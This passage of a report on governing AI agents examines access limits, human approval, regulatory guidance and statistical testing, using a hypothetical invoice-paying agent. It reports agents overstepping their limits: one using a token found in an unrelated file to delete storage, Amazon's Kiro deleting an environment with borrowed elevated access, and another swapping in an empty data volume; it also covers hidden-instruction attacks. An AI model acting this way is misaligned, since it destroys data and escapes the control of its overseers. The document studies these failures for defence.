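Several of these are specific enough for an auditor to test. For example, an auditor could try an agent's credential from the previous day and check whether the system refuses it. An expiring token would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion too, because the token the agent found in the file would no longer have worked. It would help less with the payments agent, which would receive its credential legitimately and could pay a fraudster even if the credential lasted only two minutes.

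The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also adapt separation of duties. They propose distinct roles with clear boundaries, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". They suggest that several agents approve an action when the stakes are moderate, and that a person also approve it when the stakes are high. Approval by several agents is the weakest part of this advice if the agents share a model.

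The agencies' most restrictive recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, it would stop the manufacturer's agent from paying suppliers at all. But the agencies also explain how to control agents that take high-stakes actions, and they do not define "low-risk" precisely enough to settle whether a $4,800 payment qualifies. The document does not rank its dozens of recommendations, so a small company like PocketOS would struggle to know where to begin.

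### Whether least privilege would have been enough

Both deletions can reasonably be seen as ordinary access failures. Bradley (2025), in *Replit AI*, argues that the risk "isn't (just) AI", because if developers can reach live data from their own computers, a virus or a simple mistake could destroy it too. A careless contractor with PocketOS's token could have deleted the same volume. Railway's main remedy was to delay deletions, and Replit's was to separate its databases. Neither remedy needed a better model, and engineers knew both methods long before companies had agents.

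The agencies largely agree that AI systems are IT systems, and they advise companies to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which US government managers follow, also prioritizes preventive controls, and access limits are among the most direct of these. The Kiro outage also suggests that access limits matter, since the agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access.

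This argument explains the two deletions well, but it understates what agents change. A contractor who hit a credential problem in staging probably wouldn't search unrelated files for a token and use it to delete storage. Excess access that people have ignored for years can become dangerous when an agent looks for ways to finish a task. So a company whose staff have had excess access without causing losses has little reason to expect the same of its agents.

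Least privilege also cannot prevent harm that an agent does using only the rights its task needs. Suppose the manufacturer fixes its access controls so that the agent has its own account, cannot read any other credential, and can pay at most $5,000 at a time, only to suppliers whose bank details a person has confirmed. The agent could still pay an invoice twice, pay for goods that never arrived, or pay the wrong supplier when two have similar names. At 900 invoices a day, its permissions would let it pay out up to $4.5 million a day. A daily cap would reduce that figure, but 100 mishandled invoices spread over a month would never reach it.

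In another of the agencies' examples, an agent whose job is to keep a system running might disable security updates because they require restarts. The company could remove the agent's control over updates, but an agent that schedules maintenance may need that control.

A real case may have already occurred on Railway. In *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*, the customer siriuswitje (2026) reported that during recovery work, Railway's own agent attached an empty volume to a database in place of one holding 433 MiB of data. Managing volumes is presumably part of that agent's job. The report is unverified, and the data may have survived, since the customer was asking whether the original volume still existed.

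The manufacturer could narrow the agent's rights further, for example by having the payment system refuse any payment unless the invoice, the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record agree. This would stop many of the remaining errors, but it would also send the invoice with the mistyped order number back to a queue, and the company bought the agent to handle such invoices. Access rights can limit the cost of a wrong payment but cannot ensure that the agent chooses the right one, so any judgement the company still leaves to the agent needs some other check.

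## Human approval and supervision

When a company lets an agent make a judgement, the usual check is a person who can reject or correct it. Vendors and regulators often call this a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers several arrangements that stop different failures.

### Forms of human control

| Form | What the person does | What can still go wrong at the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | Confirms each payment before it goes out | The reviewer overlooks an error |
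| Approving risky actions | Confirms only the payments that meet a rule, such as those of $5,000 or more | No rule picks out the bad payment |
| Reviewing samples | Checks some payments after the agent has made them | The money has gone, or the error is outside the sample |
| Watching with the power to interrupt | Follows the agent's work and stops it if something looks wrong | The agent finishes before the person reacts |

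Having a person watch the agent work is the weakest protection against a single bad payment. The manufacturer's agent handles 900 invoices in an eight-hour day, or one every 32 seconds. If a proper check takes three minutes, the person watching has time to check fewer than one invoice in five. They might notice 50 suppliers changing banks within an hour, but they would probably miss a single forged change of bank details.

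COSO wants human review to match the risk. It tells companies to consider, when choosing controls, how much damage an error could do, how fast it could spread and how hard it might be to detect. The review can range from redoing all of the AI system's work to sampling the exceptions. Where an agent posts only matches above a confidence threshold and leaves the rest to a person, COSO wants more than one person to approve any change to the threshold. This is sensible because lowering the threshold is the easiest way to shorten a long review queue.

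For financial reporting, COSO also says that a company is relying on the AI system if a manager approves an entry after looking only at the system's output, but not if the manager repeats the match for every item or a sample. A clerk at the manufacturer who sees "matched, 98 per cent confident" and clicks "approve" is relying on the agent's assessment of its own work. To check the match, the clerk has to open the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier record.

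"Proportionate" has no numerical definition. An auditor could object if nobody reviewed large payments, but would struggle to show that a company reviewing 1 per cent of small payments should have reviewed 5 per cent.

### What review costs

At three minutes each, checking every invoice would take:

20,000 × 3 / 60 = 1,000 hours a month

A reviewer working 150 hours a month could check 3,000 invoices, so the manufacturer would need nearly seven reviewers to check them all. It bought the agent largely to avoid that work. Checking only invoices selected by risk is much cheaper, as these invented figures illustrate.

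| Invoices selected for review | Number a month | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Payments of $5,000 or more | 1,000 | 50 |
| Missing or mismatched order numbers | 600 | 30 |
| First invoice from a supplier | 200 | 10 |
| Random sample of the rest | 200 | 10 |
| Total | 2,000 | 100 |

One reviewer could do this and still have time for the ten hours of phone calls about new bank details. But the agent mishandles about 100 invoices a month. Suppose 40 of those are in the first three groups, because difficult invoices go wrong more often, and the other 60 are scattered among 18,200 ordinary ones. A random sample of 200 ordinary invoices would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 60, and in about half of months it would contain none. So the reviewer would never see about 59 errors a month, which would cost about $89,000 if each costs $1,500.

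The errors that reviewers don't see are mostly small and look routine, such as duplicate payments. A fraudster who knows the rules can also avoid review by keeping payments just under the limit, at $4,900 for example. Choosing what to review works worst when it depends on the agent to flag its own uncertainty, since an agent that has matched the wrong order with high confidence will not flag it, and a hidden instruction could stop it from flagging anything. It is safer for the payment system to apply the rules, using facts that the agent cannot edit.

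Full review may still be worth the cost. At $40 an hour, checking the remaining 18,000 invoices would cost $36,000 a month, which the manufacturer would recover if reviewers caught 24 of the 59 errors, or about 40 per cent. But only one in 300 of those invoices is wrong, so a reviewer would spend about 15 hours on correct ones for each error. The manufacturer's decision therefore depends on how carefully reviewers keep reading when they go that long without finding an error.

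### Whether reviewers notice errors

People often follow bad AI advice even when they have the training to question it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT available. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, while those with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. It was presumably about twice as large on the three cases with planted errors, since both groups had unaltered advice on the other three.

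The trial was small, and its doctors saw errors far more often than an invoice reviewer would. Errors are probably harder to detect when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools. The participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. If invoice reviewers also missed 30 per cent of errors, full review would still pay for itself on the manufacturer's figures. But the image searches took seconds, and comparing three documents for three minutes gives a tired reviewer more opportunity to skip checks.

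The design of the review also affects how many errors people catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task, and required some of them to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error. The extra work made people less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Many approval screens have the same flaw, because they let people approve with one click but require a written explanation to reject. The manufacturer could make approving a payment take more effort too, by having the clerk first type part of the account number from the original invoice, though it would need to test whether this helps.

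Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of permission requests. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who have completed around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent.

A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. At the manufacturer, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 per cent of invoices, and one who never looked would approve 100 per cent. To tell the difference, managers could plant invoices with known errors in the queue, block those payments without the reviewer's knowledge, and count how many the reviewer stops.

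Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. It interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an agent that acts without asking may simply give its user more to interrupt, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in users being comfortable with fewer approval prompts. Programmers who interrupt late can often restore an earlier version of their code, but a company cannot reverse a payment that way.

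### How approval fails in recorded incidents

In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues examined what people could see, stop or undo in 695 incidents where a deployed agent caused harm while dealing with people. They started with 3,754 records from two public databases and narrowed them to 950 candidates before selecting the 695. They then sorted the failures into 12 types. In 453 incidents, which they call low autonomy, a person took part in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, the agent led the work.

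The study defines agents broadly, counting chatbots and Amazon's Alexa as low-autonomy agents and Tesla's Autopilot as a high-autonomy one. Its search also probably missed about 230 relevant cases, because a check of 280 of the 2,775 unselected records found 23 that qualified.

All 12 types of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people, and in 114 of these a person had been involved at every step. In another 60, somebody could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it in time, and the agent was leading the work in 54 of these. The counts cover only published incidents, but the 114 cases show that a person can take part throughout and still miss the error.

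The study describes four ways in which an approval step can fail:

- the agent skips it
- nobody has put one in front of the operation that matters
- the agent inherits the authority of the person whose approval the step requires
- reviewers come to approve everything

In an example of the second, a reconciliation agent at a financial services firm exported 45,000 customer records after someone sent it a request that read like routine administration. The export needed no approval, and the firm's system logged it only after the data had left. For the fourth, Wang and colleagues cite earlier research, because incident reports rarely record how carefully someone read before approving an action.

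People also supervise a system less attentively as they get used to it. Before one fatal Tesla crash, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The driver had used the system regularly for months. An invoice clerk supervising an AI agent has less at stake and would probably become inattentive at least as easily.

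Wang and colleagues conclude that people need controls between handing over a whole task and shutting the agent down. At the manufacturer, a clerk with doubts about one supplier should be able to hold that supplier's payments while the agent continues with the others. If the clerk's only option is to stop all 900 invoices a day, they will hesitate to intervene.

### The Kiro disruption at Amazon

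Accounts of the Kiro outage differ on what went wrong with the approval. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was acting with an engineer's elevated access. In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026), the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had let the agent make changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would have.

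Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected one service, used by customers to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said no customer had contacted it about the disruption, and denied the newspaper's claim of a second one at AWS. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default requests authorisation before taking any action, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

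These accounts are compatible on the main point, that the agent got past a check because it had an engineer's access. Wang and colleagues write that the agent bypassed the two-person sign-off, but in the newspaper's version nobody had to sign off. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but its explanation leaves out the agent's decision to delete it and does not settle what happened to Kiro's request for authorisation. Approval was an ineffective control if the engineer approved the deletion, but an unapplied one if somebody had switched the requests off.

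Amazon afterwards introduced mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. This approval rule should make overly broad roles less common. But a colleague who approves an engineer's access doesn't see what the agent later does with it, so a company would still need a separate check on destructive actions.

A second dispute followed in March, over outages on Amazon's retail site. The Financial Times reported that a senior vice president planned to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. The newspaper also reported that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the outages, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the outages (cited in Fortune, 2026).

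Amazon says only one of the retail incidents involved an AI tool. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The error reached the live system even though a person stood between that system and the AI, as an approval rule would require. To catch it, a reviewer would have needed to compare the advice with a current source, not just confirm that a human had made the change.

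### Deloitte Australia's refunded report

Ordinary professional review showed the same weakness in a case that did not involve an agent. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine the Targeted Compliance Framework, part of the country's welfare system. Deloitte's A$440,000 report contained three academic references that did not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025).

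Deloitte's report was dated 4 July 2025. On 22 August a journalist passed a welfare academic's concerns to the department (DEWR), according to letters the department released. Deloitte then disclosed that its staff had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte had broken its own policy by not telling the department about these other uses.

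The department demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 per cent of the fee. *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), by the political party The Greens, says that the Finance Department confirmed the refund to a Senate hearing. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed an independent review, after which the firm corrected the citations and the case summary but stood by its findings and recommendations.

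In her apology, the chief executive accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)). By its own account, then, the firm mainly failed to apply a control it already had. Following those processes would have helped only if they included looking up the references, because an invented book title looks just like a real one. Checking even 200 references at three minutes each would take ten hours, which is very little for a contract of this size.

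The manufacturer's reviewers face the same problem. When the agent notes that it matched an invoice to order 4417, they can't tell from the note whether order 4417 exists.

### What FINRA expects of brokerage firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, applies its existing supervision rule, Rule 3110, to agents. The rule requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that fits its business. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, says firms may wish to consider where to place human oversight of agents, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them, but it leaves those decisions to the firms.

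In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive vice president Ruppert writes that agents may be difficult to supervise because they lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may also lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. A supervisor who knows a broker's habits can tell when a trade looks odd, but has less to compare against when an agent works out its steps afresh each time. The post creates no new legal requirements.

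FINRA's report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026, suggests more concrete practices for agents, including narrow system access, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments or account changes. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that a quarter of FINRA's member firms have told it they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

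If the manufacturer were a brokerage firm and took that last suggestion literally, its agent could prepare payments but not release them. This would partly avoid the problem of the inattentive approver, because a person would have to make the payment. But it would conflict with what some firms want, since Ruppert lists agents that execute trades among those the industry is exploring.

FINRA's clearest advice on agents concerns which systems they can reach. An auditor could test within minutes whether an agent can reach the payment system, but the advice is only a suggestion, so a firm can ignore it without breaking a rule. Rule 3110 is binding, but it doesn't specify how many of an agent's trades a person should check.

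### The EU's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act is more detailed about what a human overseer must be able to do. Under Article 14, developers of "high-risk" systems have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Under the same article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires companies that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

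None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment and consumer credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the duties would probably never apply to the manufacturer's invoice agent, though they probably would apply to a bank's agent that decided on consumers' loan applications.

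Some of the duties are easy to audit. An auditor can check whether a bank has a way to stop its agent and can name the person with authority to overrule a decision. Awareness of automation bias is much harder to verify. Despite their training, the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial did worse when they were given faulty advice.

The Act also sets no general limit on an overseer's workload. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The article sets no comparable number for loans. A bank could assign one trained and fully authorised employee to 20,000 loan decisions a month, which would leave 27 seconds for each. A regulator could argue that this is not effective oversight, but could not cite a numerical limit in the law.

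## Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

A company that cannot check every action an agent takes needs evidence, before release, of how often the agent goes wrong. After release, it needs a way to notice if that rate changes. Banks have the most developed methods for both. Under model risk management, they list the models they rely on, have independent staff test them, which they call validation, and monitor them in use.

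### How banks validate a model

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate each borrower's chance of default. Its validators first check the design, or "conceptual soundness", including whether the data and assumptions suit the job. For example, a model built on homeowners' records may not work for renters. They then compare the model's predictions with what happened, a step called outcomes analysis. If the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2 per cent chance of default, about 200 should default. If 320 do, either the model is wrong or the economy has changed in a way it did not allow for, and the bank may have to adjust or rebuild it. The bank repeats this comparison while the model is in use, because its customers, products and markets change.

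The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), covers both testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Banks generally validate a model before its first use. A bank that urgently needs a model may use it before validation, but should then consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The agencies also describe "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed.

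### The assumptions an agent breaks

Validation suits the bank's default model because the model stays the same between reviews, has one stated purpose, and produces a number that the bank can later compare with actual defaults. The manufacturer's invoice agent only partly meets these conditions.

Any update to an agent's model or instructions makes earlier tests less relevant. The agent's answers also vary between runs, so a validator has to run each test more than once.

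An agent's purpose is also harder to define. When a bank extends a model to a new use, the agencies recommend that it consider analyzing that use further. This works if a person decides on the extension, but an agent may start editing purchase orders to clear a backlog without anyone deciding that it should.

Most invoices have a correct payment, so the manufacturer could run the agent on 1,000 old ones and compare its payments with those its clerks made. But if the agent reached the correct payment by changing the purchase order, the comparison would still count it as a success. Outcomes from live use also arrive late and unevenly. Underpaid suppliers will soon complain, but those paid twice may keep quiet, so an error count based on complaints would miss many duplicate payments.

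The manufacturer can still validate parts of the agent's work in the usual way, such as reading the total from a scanned invoice, which has one right answer and no side effects. It needs different tests for what the agent then does with that total, covering each action as well as the result.

### The 2026 change in US guidance

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their guidance for US banks widely known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the OCC had issued it in 2011, and the FDIC had adopted it in 2017. A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other kinds of AI remain within its scope.

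The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a model must now be "complex", and methods that apply only "mathematical" theories no longer count. A model must still turn data into "quantitative estimates". An agent that pays invoices would fit this definition poorly even without the footnote, because its main output is a payment rather than an estimate.

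The exclusion had limited legal effect. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", so the text creates no enforceable validation requirement even for a conventional default model. They also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But the exclusion did remove a shared reference. A bank's risk department could previously cite the 2011 guidance when it asked a business team for an independent test of an agent, and the team can now cite the footnote in response.

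The same footnote still directs banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for excluded systems. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell therefore concludes that agents are not exempt and that the general expectations for banking organisations still apply. The agencies can also act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. It is less clear how far this second power reaches. The OCC's *2026 News Releases* (2026) include an August announcement of a final rule to "prioritize material financial risks", and 60 wrong invoice payments might not be material to a large bank.

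The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, says the agencies will issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally and on banks' use of AI, including agents. The request had probably not appeared by early December. A joint request would normally be in both the OCC's news releases and its *2026 Bulletins* (2026), but it is missing from the releases up to 4 December and from the bulletins up to 2 December.

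The OCC has partly filled the gap on its own. In November 2026 it gave its examiners a framework that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, with sixteen components that include testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, it says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

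The framework also brings back some model risk management. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), certain principles "may be instructive" for agents, but a bank may adjust how often and how independently it tests an agent based on how quickly the agent changes and how unpredictable it is. Before release, a bank may document what the agent is and is not designed to do, which systems it can reach, and when a person should review or suspend it. The law firm notes that the framework contains no enforceable standards and creates no new expectations of banks.

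Examiners have nonetheless been asking banks about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June, citing Reuters, that regulators had begun to raise AI in routine examinations. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, citing six people familiar with the matter, that regulators were stepping up their scrutiny of AI. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, now have sample questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI.

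Opinion on the change is divided. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have usable tools even without new rules. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects that bankers now have to settle many concerns about agents themselves. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Harker is right that examiners can ask for test results without an agent-specific rule, but they have no agreed minimum for judging whether a bank has tested enough.

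### Whether existing rules elsewhere cover agents

Regulators in other countries have mostly tried to apply their existing rules to AI, as FINRA has done for US brokerage firms. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing ones, such as its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks' financial soundness, defines a model more broadly than the US agencies do. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) covers systems with qualitative output, so an agent would fit the definition more easily, but the principles apply only to banks that use their own models to calculate capital.

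Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, took nearly the opposite approach to the US. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect in May 2027, explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods in its definition of a model. Australia relies on broad standards, such as those for operational risk. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission issued a circular on generative language models in 2024. For high-risk uses such as investment advice, it expects firms to validate the model, test whether rewording a prompt changes the answer, and have a person check the output before a client receives it. These concrete tests cover what a model writes but not the actions an agent takes.

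Singapore has addressed agents most directly. The Monetary Authority of Singapore named them in the AI risk guidelines it proposed in November 2025. In July 2026, it and industry partners published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, which Hsu and colleagues describe as a reference model. In this model, software checks an agent's identity, delegated authority and risk limits before each action, and records the decision in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The checks therefore do not depend on the agent behaving as it did in testing.

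The claim that existing rules already cover agents is correct about responsibility, since none of these regulators accepts that a firm can escape its duties by having an agent do the work. The claim is weaker on testing. If a bank tried an invoice agent on 50 old invoices, found no mistakes and released it to pay suppliers, an examiner in any of these countries could criticise the testing as inadequate. But the examiner would have to argue from general words such as "effective" or "proportionate", because the texts set no minimum number of tests for such an agent. Singapore's reference model would limit the damage if the bank adopted it, but would not make the 50 tests more informative.

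### What a clean test proves

Statisticians have a simple way to work out how informative a test is. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, an agent that completes 1,000 test runs without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. At the manufacturer, that would mean 60 wrong payments among 20,000 invoices a month, though the true number may well be lower, even zero.

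| Test runs with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Wrong payments a month |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 6 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 |

To show that the agent makes no more than one wrong payment a month, the manufacturer would need 60,000 error-free runs, or three months' worth of invoices. It would need another 60,000 after every change that could affect the result.

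Testing is much better at finding common errors than rare ones. An agent that mishandles one invoice in 200 would make about five mistakes in 1,000 runs, and the chance of it making none is below 1 per cent. The manufacturer could discover its agent's ordinary error rate with a fairly small test before release. But if the agent also merges the wrong supplier records once in every 10,000 invoices, a test of 1,000 would miss this about 90 per cent of the time, and the agent would then do it about twice a month after release.

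The rule also assumes that the test runs are representative. If the manufacturer tests only invoices from last spring and a large supplier has since changed its layout, 1,000 clean runs provide almost no information about the new layout. Validators often add difficult cases for this reason. These cases help them discover how an agent fails, but the raw failure rate from such a test no longer matches the rate in daily work.

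Testing cannot be representative of attacks, because attackers choose what to send. If testers try 200 hidden instructions and none works, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, by the rule of three. At that rate, a fraudster who sends 100 different attempts has a 78 per cent chance of at least one success, and can keep using any wording that works reliably.

Engineers who build safety-critical systems have long faced the same problem. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that testing alone is not enough to assure systems that pose significant risks. The manufacturer would get the missing evidence from the design. If the payment system refuses every payment to an account that a person has not confirmed, the company does not need 60,000 runs to show that the agent cannot make such a payment. It has to test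 the payment system's rule, which is conventional software and gives the same answer every time.

### Utah's staged approval of AI prescribers

In October 2026 Utah began a staged test of this kind with patients, a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

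Suppose the physicians find nothing wrong at any stage. After 100 patients, the highest plausible error rate by the rule of three is 3 per cent. At that rate, 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription before a doctor looked at it. After 500 patients without an error, the highest plausible rate falls to 0.6 per cent, or six in 1,000. A serious problem that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 61 per cent chance of not occurring among the first 500.

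These figures do not make the pilot reckless, because Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so most mistakes should be mild and easy to reverse. That restriction probably protects patients more than the review of the first 500 does. The same two thresholds would be far too low for an AI that prescribed blood thinners. The calculation also assumes that the physicians notice every error, which is optimistic because people tend to defer to AI advice.

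An earlier Utah pilot shows that it matters whether reviewers count patients or renewals. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes as routine work based on guidelines. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs and that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account of the same pilot, reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals of each drug class and that about 10 per cent are sampled from then on.

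If each patient renews one drug, 250 patients would provide just over one test per drug on average. An AI that handled blood pressure tablets well and one antidepressant badly could easily pass. With 250 error-free renewals in every drug class, the highest plausible error rate would be 1.2 per cent for each class separately. Similarly, the manufacturer would learn more about its agent's payments by setting a minimum number to review for each kind of invoice, such as scanned invoices, those in foreign currencies and those with changed bank details, than by reviewing the first 1,000 payments.

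### How Agent Reliability Profiles measure an agent

Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, and colleagues propose an Agent Reliability Profile, meant to give banks and their examiners a standard form for such tests. They say the April exclusion left a "vacuum" in supervisors' expectations. Their paper appeared in September, two months before the OCC's framework for examiners.

To check a profile's claims about an agent, testers give it routine tasks, difficult ones, tasks outside its remit and material with hidden instructions. They also cause tool failures and delay the person who is supposed to take over. They run the same task repeatedly and record several results separately:

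- how often the agent completes the task
- whether equivalent inputs lead to the same result
- how often it breaks a rule or attempts a prohibited action, and how often a control blocks the attempt
- whether it recognises a task outside its remit and stops
- how well and how quickly it recovers from a failure

Hsu and colleagues avoid combining these into one score. They also set "floors", minimum conditions the agent must meet whatever its average performance. An agent that completed 99 per cent of its tasks but attempted one catastrophic action would get no profile. This corrects a weakness of ordinary outcomes analysis, in which one disaster among 1,000 good results appears as 99.9 per cent accuracy.

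The same rule applies to the quality of the evidence. Each profile has a separate assurance level for each of the agent's autonomy, setting, actions and controls, and the lowest of the four becomes the headline level. A bank that paid an independent assessor to verify only the agent's setting could not advertise the whole profile as independently verified.

Testers also check whether human reviewers actually scrutinize what they approve. If an agent is supposed to need approval for every important action, testers examine how long reviewers take, how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal, and whether they catch planted errors. If the logs show that reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent moves to a higher autonomy tier because it is in effect working alone. At the manufacturer, if a clerk approved 200 payments in ten minutes, the agent would move to a higher tier even with its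 settings unchanged.

Measuring agents one at a time may not suit the largest firms. Hsu and colleagues cite BNY, a US bank where 20,000 employees are building agents on a shared platform. They propose giving such a platform its own profile, including a claim about what no agent on it can do. This would save a lot of repeated testing, but a single counterexample would disprove the claim and cancel the profile of every agent that depends on it.

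So far the paper has no findings about real agents. Its examples are hypothetical, and its research plan lists basic questions that nobody has answered, including how many times to repeat a test when results vary. The number of runs affects how strict a floor is. "No attempted catastrophic action" is a strict condition in a test of 60,000 runs but a weak one in a test of 100, where a clean result would still leave a rate of 3 per cent plausible. A profile should therefore state the number of runs beside each floor, so that readers can apply the rule of three.

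The one-month expiry in the paper's examples adds to the testing required. If the manufacturer wanted to show each month that its agent made no more than one wrong payment in 20,000, it would have to run three times as many test invoices as real ones. In practice, it would rely on the profile to find common errors and confirm that the technical limits work, and would need other evidence about rare failures.

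### Why monitoring can miss a destructive act

Monitoring after release can use far more data than a test, since the manufacturer's agent handles about 4,500 real invoices a week. The usual method is to check a sample, calculate the error rate and compare it with the rate at release to detect any lasting change, which is called drift.

Suppose a reviewer checks 500 invoices a week. At the normal rate of one error in 200, the sample should contain two or three errors. The manufacturer might set an alarm at eight errors, which chance alone would trigger about once every four or five years. If an update then doubled the error rate, the sample would contain five errors on average, and the alarm would go off in only about one week in eight. By the time it did, the agent would typically have made about 170 extra mistakes, costing roughly $250,000. An alarm at six errors would detect the change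 in about 38 per cent of weeks but would also produce a false alarm about twice a year.

A fixed test can detect some changes sooner. The manufacturer could run the same 1,000 old invoices through the agent every week, without releasing any payments, and compare each answer with the previous week's. If about ten answers normally differ between runs and 60 differ one week, something has probably changed. This would often reveal an unannounced update by the supplier, but only if the update affected the kinds of invoice in the set.

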